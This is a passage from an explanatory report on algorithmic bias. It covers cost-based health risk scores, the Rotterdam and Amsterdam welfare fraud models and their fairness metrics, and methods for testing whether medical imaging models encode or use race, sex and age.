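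Removing features can reduce this bias, but even a well-chosen set leaves some of it, because a model trained to predict cost still weights each illness by its cost rather than by the patient's need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that spending on Black patients was $1,801 lower than on white patients with the same number of illnesses, but $1,144 lower when they held the specific illnesses constant. The remaining $657 comes from differences in which illnesses the patients had. A cost model that used only diagnoses would therefore still score Black patients roughly $657 lower than white patients with the same number of illnesses.

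How much removal helps also depends on how strong the proxies are. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) added label bias to several datasets and found that it did more harm where other features revealed the protected attribute. In two datasets with weak proxies, even the maximum label bias caused no significant difference in equalized odds. This fits Jones and Glocker's finding that corrupted labels did little damage when a model could not distinguish the groups.

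### Choosing a better label

Replacing cost with a measure of health is an improvement, but health records leave out chronic conditions that nobody has diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates this with a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes, based on age, race and body mass index. Counting the undiagnosed cases found by blood tests showed that the model underestimated the risk of diabetes for every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Including race as an input did not correct this error, because the label the model was trained to predict left out undiagnosed cases.

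The laboratory results in the hospital study are valuable for the same reason, since they do not depend on a doctor having made a diagnosis, although they exist only for patients who were tested. If collecting the true outcome for everyone is too expensive, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small sample. The sample may be too small to train a model on, but a developer can use it to check which features help.

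Another approach is to compare candidate labels before choosing one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a metric, AEquity, based on how easily a model learns from each group's data. Among patients predicted to be at high risk, the metric differed between Black and white patients by 0.47 when the label was total cost. When the label was chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant, though significant racial differences remained among lower-risk patients.

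The right label also depends on the decision. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* explains that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, predicts spending to set its payments to private health plans. Cost is a more natural label for that purpose than for choosing patients who need a nurse, although using it can still carry past underspending into future payments.

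### Are cost-based scores still in use?

In written testimony to the US Senate titled *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms he and his colleagues had studied were still in use, but he gave no count. He also said that many developers sell tools that predict cost as measures of "health risks" or "health needs", and proposed that public insurance programmes stop paying for tools mislabelled in this way. Under his proposal, buyers would test a tool's predictions against its stated target on independent data, for each protected group, without needing to see inside the model.

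More recent sources suggest that the practice continues. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmes in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, typically choose patients by their predicted cost or predicted hospital use. *Predicting high-cost healthcare users* presents new models of this kind for Norway, with the previous year's costs among the key predictors, and suggests using the models to guide preventive care.

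Sheth and colleagues question the assumption that the patients at highest risk are the ones a programme can help most. A patient on a ventilator will have very high bills but can gain little from a care coordinator's call. In Washington State, one group of clinics kept ranking high-risk patients by their predicted emergency visits and hospital stays. Another group switched to ranking them by how much the programme was predicted to reduce those visits. The top thirds of the two rankings had only about a fifth of their patients in common.

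The clinics that switched had 92 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months than expected, from a baseline of about 188. The reductions were 65 for Black patients and 106 for white patients, but both estimates were too imprecise to show a real difference. The clinics were not assigned at random, and all but one of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that runs the programme. The programme reached about 31% of the patients, and visits among them fell by 208 per 1,000 patient-months. That would account for a fall of only about 64 across the whole group, so some of the reduction may have had other causes.

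## Can careful feature choice and reweighted data make a fraud model fair?

A hospital can replace cost with a measure of health, but a welfare office that wants to predict fraud has little to train a model on except its own past investigations. Two Dutch cities trained models on such investigations. Rotterdam used almost everything it had on file. Amsterdam chose its features carefully, tested the model for bias and tried to correct what it found.

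### Rotterdam's 315 features

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. Some had to hand over bank statements, and officials counted toothbrushes in the homes of others. Some people lost their benefits over small errors. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model through records requests. The city refused to release the training data, but then disclosed it by accident in the code behind a set of charts.

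The model's 315 features included age, sex, neighbourhood and the length of a person's last relationship. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, 54 of these features recorded caseworkers' subjective assessments. One field showed only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.

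Race, ethnicity and birthplace were not among the features, but about 20 features described language. They covered how well a person spoke Dutch, which other language they spoke, and whether they had met the Dutch-language requirement for welfare recipients. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination by origin.

To measure the effect of language, the journalists made two copies of the data on 12,707 people. They set everyone's Dutch to poor in one copy and good in the other, and changed nothing else. The model rated 2.22 times as many people high-risk with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. When the journalists changed only sex, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. When they changed several features at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

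These tests show that the model used language and sex, but not how often it was wrong about each group, because the city withheld the labels. There were other reasons to distrust it, though:

- About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Many of the training cases came from tips or from checks on particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood.
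- Age influenced the score most, and younger people scored higher. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.
- The label did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud. If people with weak Dutch misread more forms, the model would treat them as likelier cheats.

By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding violations than picking people at random.

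Rotterdam changed the features four times before it abandoned the model. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) report that the changes made in 2021 included dropping sex and several language features. The city kept the number of children and the age at first childbirth, which it calculated from the mother's age. A feature like that can reveal a person's sex. The researchers also object that hardly any of the features concerned what people had done.

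*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports how an advisory committee convened by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit judged each feature. The committee would allow age, missed appointments and reminders to hand in documents, but it rejected sex, neighbourhood, literacy, number of children and assertiveness. It also wanted cities to keep selecting some people at random, so that a model's past flags would not determine all of its future data.

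### Amsterdam's 15 features

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers there screen each new welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening, send fewer people to investigators, and find errors in a larger share of the cases it sent. A flag could delay payments that people badly needed, though it did not mean an automatic refusal.

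Among the model's 15 features, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) mentions earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Amsterdam left out sex and nationality, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. It also removed age after the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected that using it was discriminatory, although Algorithm Audit's committee accepted it.

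Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its features, so staff could see what had raised an applicant's score. But they could not tell from the contribution of the number of addresses whether that number was a proxy for a migration background, or whether the label was right.

The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that over half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The training data covered only people the city had already investigated, so it held little information about ordinary applicants.

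### One model, opposite verdicts

The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model. A false positive here is a person the model flagged whose application did not merit investigation.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
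|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged ÷ whole group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ those who did not merit investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the fourth, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

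Converting the percentages into people shows how both can be true. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, including 177 who did not merit investigation. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged 346, including 137 who did not. The percentages imply that about 597 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants merited investigation, compared with 470 of the Dutch. As with COMPAS, the measures conflict because the base rates are unequal. These base rates are close to those in the training data and far above 7%, so the table is a poor guide to error rates among ordinary applicants.

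The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that each group should bear equally. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

The city's measure can show perfect equality even when non-Dutch applicants with sound applications are more likely to be wrongly flagged than their Dutch counterparts. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70%, the same as the Dutch share, it would still have wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. Only about 403 of those 1,000 did not merit investigation, so 34% of that group would have been wrongly flagged, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation.

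Of the four measures, all except the share flagged also depend on the labels. If biased investigators had wrongly confirmed one in ten of the apparently correct flags against non-Dutch applicants, the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would be 40% instead of 33%, and the apparent disadvantage of Dutch applicants would disappear.

### What the reweighting did

By the city's measure, the original model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same test on the caseworkers the model was meant to replace, which agencies rarely do, and found the opposite pattern. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so the model had not simply copied their biases.

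The city then retrained the model, giving some training cases more weight than others. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 1,000 cases, half from each nationality group.

| | Merited investigation | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Western nationality | 200 cases, weight 1.25 | 300 cases, weight 0.83 |
| Non-Western nationality | 300 cases, weight 0.83 | 200 cases, weight 1.25 |

1. Before weighting, 60% of the non-Western cases and 40% of the Western ones merited investigation. A model can use this difference through any feature that reveals nationality.
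2. The weights make each of the four cells count as 250 cases.
3. Both groups now have a weighted rate of 50%, so nationality no longer helps to predict the label.
4. The model trains on the weighted cases. If a feature such as the number of addresses had predicted the label only by revealing nationality, it would lose its value. If it also predicted errors within each group, the model could still use it.

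The city needed applicants' nationality to calculate the weights, but the model still did not receive it as a feature.

In the city's tests, the reweighting largely achieved its aim. Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and so did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth checking.

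But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. The city later said it had not looked at whether applicants had children. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially.

Lighthouse Reports overstates the theorem by describing this last trade-off as mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ. The theorem rules out satisfying certain fairness measures together, but several of them can still improve at once. Better evidence about applicants could reduce both kinds of error. Reweighting provides no new evidence, so it is more likely to shift errors from one group to another.

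Reweighting also tries to remove the difference between the groups' labels without establishing its cause. Weerts (2026) makes this criticism of fairness methods in general in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. If some old labels are biased, nobody can tell from the data which ones, so equalising the error rates may spare the wrong people from being flagged.

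### The pilot

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for the model, an employee reviewed each flag before a full investigation could begin, and another employee made the final decision. Before the pilot, the city stated in that entry that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

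The pilot results contradicted this. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones. Both biases were the reverse of the original model's. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations than before, and that these were barely more likely to uncover a problem.

The city's account of performance is more favourable. According to the research platform openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on whether the model performed well, but neither shows that it was fair.

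### Why did the bias change direction?

Lighthouse Reports suspect that the cutoff for a flag, a score of 0.56, was too low. The city had trained the model on data in which over half the cases merited investigation, so its scores were probably too high for ordinary applicants. If 70 of 1,000 ordinary applicants merited investigation, and the model made errors at the same rates as for the Dutch applicants in the table, it would correctly flag 31 people and wrongly flag 240. The real figures were probably less extreme, since most ordinary applications should be easier to clear than those that had already aroused suspicion. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of flags, but a low cutoff does not explain why the bias reversed.

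The reweighting may have overcorrected. It cancelled the link between nationality and the label in past investigations. If that link was weaker among 2023 applicants, the same weights would have lowered non-Dutch applicants' scores too far. This could explain the reversal for nationality, but it doesn't easily explain the one for sex, which the city had not tried to correct.

The reversal could also be due to chance. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, or 22% more women than men. A gap at least this large would arise by chance almost one time in five. If twice as many people were wrongly flagged in each group, the same percentage gap would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The percentage alone therefore does not show how strong the evidence of a reversal is.

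The investigators' judgements may also have affected the result. A person counts as wrongly flagged if an investigator decides there was nothing worth pursuing. If investigators judged men and non-Dutch applicants more strictly, fewer flags against those groups would count as mistakes, whether the model or a caseworker had raised them. This would fit both the pilot and the caseworkers' earlier record, in which women and Dutch nationals also appeared to be wrongly flagged more often, but it would not explain why the original model showed the opposite pattern.

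The available data are not enough to settle this question. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals for each group. It could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new results for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation. It also noted that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

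### Was stopping the right decision?

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate, but wanted about 12 more months to refine it.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought that refinement could not solve the problem. Before the pilot, he had warned that reweighting by nationality might leave migrant women worse off, and that correcting for them might still leave people in certain postcodes worse off. Each additional correction needs enough cases from a smaller group to reveal a bias. The Participation Council made the more basic objection that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when, by its estimate,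 around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. This is a fair reason not to treat the old process as neutral, but it does not show that the model was better, and the pilot produced no evidence to justify replacing one biased process with another.

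The city has since looked for a way to measure the human bias. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the council, Groot Wassink accepts that the city cannot fully prevent bias and announces a trial that adds random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would show how often investigators find errors among people nobody suspected, which could not be learned from the training data or the pilot. The investigators would still have to judge each group's files by the same standard.

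## How can one tell whether a model is using a protected attribute?

Amsterdam's staff could see how much each feature contributed to a score, but not whether the feature was acting as a proxy. A neural network that reads images is even harder to check, because its inputs are pixels and a single pixel means little by itself. Much of the evidence on this problem comes from medical imaging, where large public collections of scans include the patient's sex, age and sometimes race.

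A network turns each image into a *representation*, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes a prediction. The representation *encodes* an attribute if a new classifier can learn to predict the attribute from those numbers. The model *uses* the attribute if its predictions depend on that information. A model must encode an attribute to use it, but may encode many attributes without using them.

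### Reading race from an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to recognise patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally assumed nobody could do. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They also worked on scans from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

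The researchers looked for an ordinary explanation and did not find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached only 0.65. The information was also spread across the image, and a ninth of the image was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. When a filter removed everything except fine texture, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray, but networks could still predict race from it. A developer therefore can't remove information about race by cutting out one part of the image.

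All these networks were trained to predict race, and a network trained to find disease might ignore it. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that AI models appear to use their ability to predict race to produce different outcomes for different racial groups, but they inferred this from earlier reports of unequal error rates, and their own experiments established no new disparity.

### Encoding without use

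To test whether a diagnostic network encodes race, researchers usually freeze all of it except the last layer, then train a new last layer to predict race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain why a positive result is little evidence that the network uses race in its diagnoses. In an invented example, the frozen layers represent each patient as two numbers, *u* and *v*. The diagnosis depends on *u* + *v*, race depends on *u* − *v*, and the sum and the difference are unrelated among patients. The new layer can recover race perfectly by subtracting, even though the diagnosis carries no information about race.

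Glocker and colleagues then ran the test on networks that could not have learned about race from X-rays. The table shows how well Black patients in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, could be identified from each network's representation.

| What the network had learned before the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| To find disease in X-rays of all patients | 0.78 |
| To find disease in X-rays of white patients only | 0.79 |
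| To classify everyday photographs | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.67 |

An AUC of 0.78 therefore doesn't establish whether the diagnostic network learned anything about race during its training. When the researchers inspected the network's representation directly, they saw no obvious separation by race or sex, but statistical tests suggested some association between race and the final scores. They concluded that they had no strong evidence that the network used a protected attribute, but could not rule out a weak effect.

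Making a model encode race less strongly does not reliably reduce unequal performance. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) tried to confine a network to the lungs by either cropping the X-ray to a box around them or blacking out everything else. They trained the network on one collection of X-rays and tested it on another.

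| | Race AUC | Diagnostic AUC | Average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Cropping helped a little on both counts. Blacking out removed the most racial information but left the gap as large as before, and it made diagnosis worse.

### Shortcut testing

If a model uses an attribute, then making it encode more of that attribute should make its predictions less fair, and making it encode less should make them fairer. If the model encodes the attribute without using it, neither change should affect fairness. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a procedure. Its main example is a network that detects effusion (fluid around the lungs) and may be using the patient's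 age.

1. Attach a second output to the network, which predicts age from the same representation as the diagnosis.
2. Train many copies, each time multiplying the age output's effect on the representation by a different number. A positive multiplier makes the representation encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes age harder to recover. Zero gives ordinary training.
3. Freeze each copy and train a fresh predictor of age on its representation. The smaller the predictor's error in years, the stronger the encoding.
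4. Measure how much each copy's true and false positive rates change with the patient's age.
5. Check whether, across all the copies, stronger encoding goes with greater unfairness.

Each test used 125 networks, with five random starts for each of 25 multipliers. On a public collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a network trained only to predict age was off by 6.4 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone. The copies' errors spanned the range between these two figures. The diagnostic network had an error of about 12 years with ordinary training, so it encoded age only weakly.

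To check the procedure, Brown and colleagues also created datasets for which they knew what result to expect. In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older than the rest. The researchers left out some of the images to make a biased dataset with an age difference of 11 years and a balanced one with almost none. They then applied the test to two other tasks, finding enlarged hearts in CheXpert, with race as the attribute, and recognising acne in photographs of skin, with age as the attribute. In the table, a positive correlation means that copies with stronger encoding were less fair.

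| Task and attribute | Correlation between encoding and unfairness | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 0.22 | Yes |
| Effusion and age, biased data | 0.67 | Yes |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | −0.12 | No |
| Enlarged heart and race | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne and age | 0.18 | No |

The effusion results also show that how well a model encodes an attribute can be a misleading guide to whether the model uses it. Brown and colleagues selected networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of the patient's age in the networks trained on balanced data, compared with 47% in those trained on biased data.

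Changing the acne model's encoding of age had no significant effect on fairness, even though the model encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older people. Patients with acne were also 18.6 years younger on average than the others. Brown and colleagues suggest that the unfairness may have another cause, such as conditions that look different in different groups or unreliable labels. But the correlation for acne was 0.18, only slightly below the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. With about 100 networks in each test, a difference that small could easily be chance, so the acne result is weak evidence that the model ignores age.

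The procedure has other limits. It detects a shortcut but does not measure how much harm the shortcut does. It requires patients' recorded attributes and enough patients in each group to measure error rates precisely. It also requires the training data and the means to train the network repeatedly, so an outsider with access only to the finished product cannot run it. Finally, someone has to judge how large a gain in accuracy is "considerable", because Brown and colleagues count an attribute's effect as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without making it considerably more accurate, even if the attribute really does affect the disease.

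The change in encoding must also be large enough to show whether the model uses the attribute. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* reports that, in a model that reads pathology reports, deleting the parts of the representation that mattered most for predicting both race and cancer site hardly changed accuracy or fairness. Perhaps the model had not been using race, but the deletion may also have left most of the racial information in place, since it was spread thinly across the representation. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, were more thorough, erasing everything about sex, race and age that a linear classifier could recover from representations of chest X-rays. Differences between age groups in the rate of missed disease shrank, which suggests that the diagnoses had depended on some of the erased information.

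### Do corrected models stay fair at another hospital?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They compared how often each network missed disease in different groups and found gaps of up to 30% between age groups. Networks that encoded a protected attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 for the five combinations of attribute and diagnosis they report.

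This can be reconciled with Brown and colleagues' finding that encoding is a poor indicator of fairness, because the two studies made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared networks trained on the same data. Brown and colleagues also found a link among such networks, but it did not hold across networks trained on different data. Yang and colleagues' correlations are still weaker evidence of use than a shortcut test, because their networks differed in other training settings, which could have affected both encoding and error rates.

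With ordinary training on the Boston data, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Several correction methods closed this gap with similar overall accuracy. However, in recognising healthy X-rays, the networks with the smallest gaps in error rates tended to have the largest gaps in calibration, as one would expect from the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues.

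Accuracy carried over to the other collections, but fairness often did not. Yang and colleagues checked 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute to see whether networks that were fairer in Boston were also fairer elsewhere. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age. It was negative in five combinations, so choosing the fairest network in Boston would tend to give other hospitals a less fair one. It was positive but weak in three more.

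A model can become unfair on new data if its performance worsens more for one group than another. One network, trained on the Stanford X-rays, misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, leaving it 3.2 points higher for women.

A hospital that buys a model usually cannot ask the developer to test it on the hospital's own patients first. Yang and colleagues therefore compared rules for choosing a network using only the original data. Across 42 test settings, choosing the network that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps between groups, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. Although encoding is a poor guide to a model's current behavior, it indicates what could go wrong later. A link between age and disease may be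 harmless in one hospital and misleading in the next, and a network that barely encodes age cannot rely on that link in either.

### Pathology slides

Models can recover some demographic information from the thin slices of tissue that pathologists use to diagnose cancer, even though the tissue does not appear to reveal who the patient is. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, tested this on 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients of a New York health system. Averaged over the organs, their models recovered sex with an AUC of 0.83, age group with 0.73 and race with 0.66. Results varied widely by organ. The AUC was 0.97 for sex from stomach tissue and 0.53, close to guessing, for race from pancreas tissue.

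One possible reason is that different groups get different diseases. But when Chen and colleagues compared only patients with similar diagnoses, the average AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.02. They stress that these results do not show that a diagnostic model uses the information, and that unequal performance would not show it either. The results are more useful for deciding where to look, since a model for skin samples has far more opportunity to use race than one for pancreas samples.

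A team at Harvard went further and concluded that pathology models do rely on such information. Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* reports that the team tested four models on 20 types of cancer and found unequal accuracy in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. The team offered three explanations: some groups had supplied fewer samples, some cancers were rarer in certain groups, and the models identified cancer types partly by mutations that were less common in some groups. But none of these explanations requires a model to recognise the patient's group. For example, a model trained on few samples from young women may simply be bad at diagnosing them.

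The team's better evidence for its conclusion comes from testing a remedy. When it retrained the models to play down differences between demographic groups, the disparities fell by about 88%. However, the training also emphasised differences between cancers, which may account for part of the improvement. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* describes an earlier project that narrowed the gaps by switching to large general-purpose pathology models. Chen and colleagues recovered sex, age and race from the representations of a model of this type, so bias can fall without the model encoding less information about these attributes.

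### What simpler tests miss

Most auditors cannot retrain a model, so they start by comparing its error rates for different groups. A gap can come from the test data instead of the model. Glocker and colleagues found that their network wrongly classified 23% of sick Black patients in CheXpert as healthy, compared with 20% of sick white patients. After they resampled the test data so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and rates of disease, both figures were 20%. For effusion, the network found 71% of cases in Black patients and 77% in white patients before resampling, and 72% and 78% after. This gap needs another explanation, but error rates can't show whether race is part of it.

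Comparing a model with human experts can narrow down the explanations for gaps in its accuracy between patient groups. If a disease were simply harder to see in some patients, radiologists should struggle with them too. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found larger gaps for a leading X-ray model than for board-certified radiologists. The model missed more disease in women, younger people and Black patients.

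Equal error rates do not rule out the use of a protected attribute. Hardt and colleagues' two hypothetical lenders, one relying on the language spoken at home and the other on income, had identical error rates for every group.

Another test changes one attribute and holds the rest fixed, as journalists did when they switched the Dutch-language fields in Rotterdam's welfare data. This shows directly that a model's output depends on a feature, and it needs no labels. But it can miss proxies. Suppose the lender in the loan example approves everyone in the east of the city and refuses everyone in the west. Switching an applicant's group changes nothing, because group is not an input, yet the lender approves 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. Switching the neighbourhood changes every decision, but it would do so even if neighbourhood were a legitimate feature. The test can also create profiles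 that rarely occur, such as a newly arrived refugee with perfect Dutch, and the model's outputs for these may be a poor guide to its outputs for real applicants.

Researchers can't simply change a race field in an X-ray or a photograph, so they compare images that are alike in other respects. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) made this comparison for a model that describes skin conditions without being given the patient's skin type. Among images of the same disease, annotators had marked redness at very different rates on light and dark skin, with an odds ratio of 0.17, where 1 would mean no difference. The model's odds ratio was 0.25, so it had learned most of the annotators' pattern from the images, possibly from skin colour itself. However, images of the same disease may still differ in ways other than skin type.

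Feature attributions divide a prediction among the inputs. Like the contributions that Amsterdam's staff saw, they don't show whether a feature is acting as a proxy. For an image, the attribution is a heat map of the areas that mattered most. A map centred on the lungs doesn't rule out the use of race, because the lungs also carry information about race. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the areas that such maps marked as important for recognising race, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares attributions over a whole dataset rather than image by image, but its evidence is also only correlational. Language models can describe their reasoning in words, but the description may omit a bias that affected the decision.

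### Auditing without group data

All tests that compare groups require knowing who belongs to which group, but privacy law often prevents organisations from holding that information. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried to audit an algorithm without it. The Dutch Executive Agency for Education, which administers student grants, used the algorithm from 2012 to 2023 to give students risk scores. The audit covered more than 250,000 students.

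The auditors used a clustering tool, which groups people with similar features without data on anyone's race or origin, then searches for clusters that the algorithm treats unusually badly. If the lender above had deleted group membership from its files, the tool could still find a cluster of applicants in the west whom the lender always refuses. An expert would then have to discover that 90% of them belong to group 0 and judge whether the lender has a good reason to refuse them.

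In the student data, the tool found a disparity between students with a non-European migration background and everyone else. Investigators already knew of this disparity, so the case is a good check on the tool, but it does not show how often the tool would find a problem nobody had suspected. Clusters can also be too coarse to isolate a small group. On the other hand, if a protected group does not differ noticeably from others in any of the features, the algorithm has little means of treating its members differently. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for experts, who must decide whether a disparity amounts to discrimination.

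### Looking for associations nobody suspected

Sometimes an auditor doesn't even know which attribute to worry about. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, built a search tool for vision-language models that rank images by how well they match a text. Such a ranking has no correct answer, so there are no error rates to compare. SPELUNKA works as follows:

1. A second model writes a caption for every image in a collection, such as a set of faces.
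2. A language model extracts the things each caption mentions, such as "smiling" or "tie", and the tool merges terms that mean the same.
3. The model under test ranks the images for a query, such as "person".
4. The tool compares how often each term appears among the top images and in the whole collection, and reports the differences that are too large to be chance.

For the query "person", the share of Asian women in one model's top images was 19 percentage points higher than in the whole collection, and the share of Asian men was 17 points higher. For the query "good", the same model favoured smiling faces.

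The captions may be biased too, but Parent and colleagues show that this need not spoil the result. If the captioning model mentions a smile in a share α of the images that have one and a share β of those that don't, then

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference.

Suppose 20% of all faces and 30% of the top faces are smiling, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.1. The captions then mention smiles for 22% of all faces and 28% of the top ones. The difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6, but its direction is right whenever α is larger than β.

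The formula assumes that the captioning model is equally reliable on the top images and on the rest. If it detected only half the smiles among the top images, it would mention smiles for 22% of both groups, and the difference would vanish. This could happen if the captioning model and the model under test had learned related biases from similar data. Parent and colleagues got similar results with other captioning models, which makes this problem less likely but still possible.

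They also repeated the search on a second collection of faces. Of the 15 associations they could compare, 14 had the same direction in both collections, so most seem to come from the models rather than from one set of pictures. But some were much weaker in the second collection. A preference for people in shirts, for example, dropped from 6 points to less than half a point. SPELUNKA can find only what a caption would mention, so it would miss the kind of signal that lets a network predict race from an X-ray.

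## How does adversarial removal work, and how much does it remove?

In a shortcut test, researchers attach a second output to a diagnostic network and use it to make the patient's age harder to recover. Adversarial debiasing uses the same technique as a remedy. Developers train two networks together. The *predictor* learns the label, such as whether a borrower will repay, and the *adversary* learns to guess the protected attribute from what the predictor produces. Training adjusts the predictor so that it still predicts the label but the adversary's guesses get worse.

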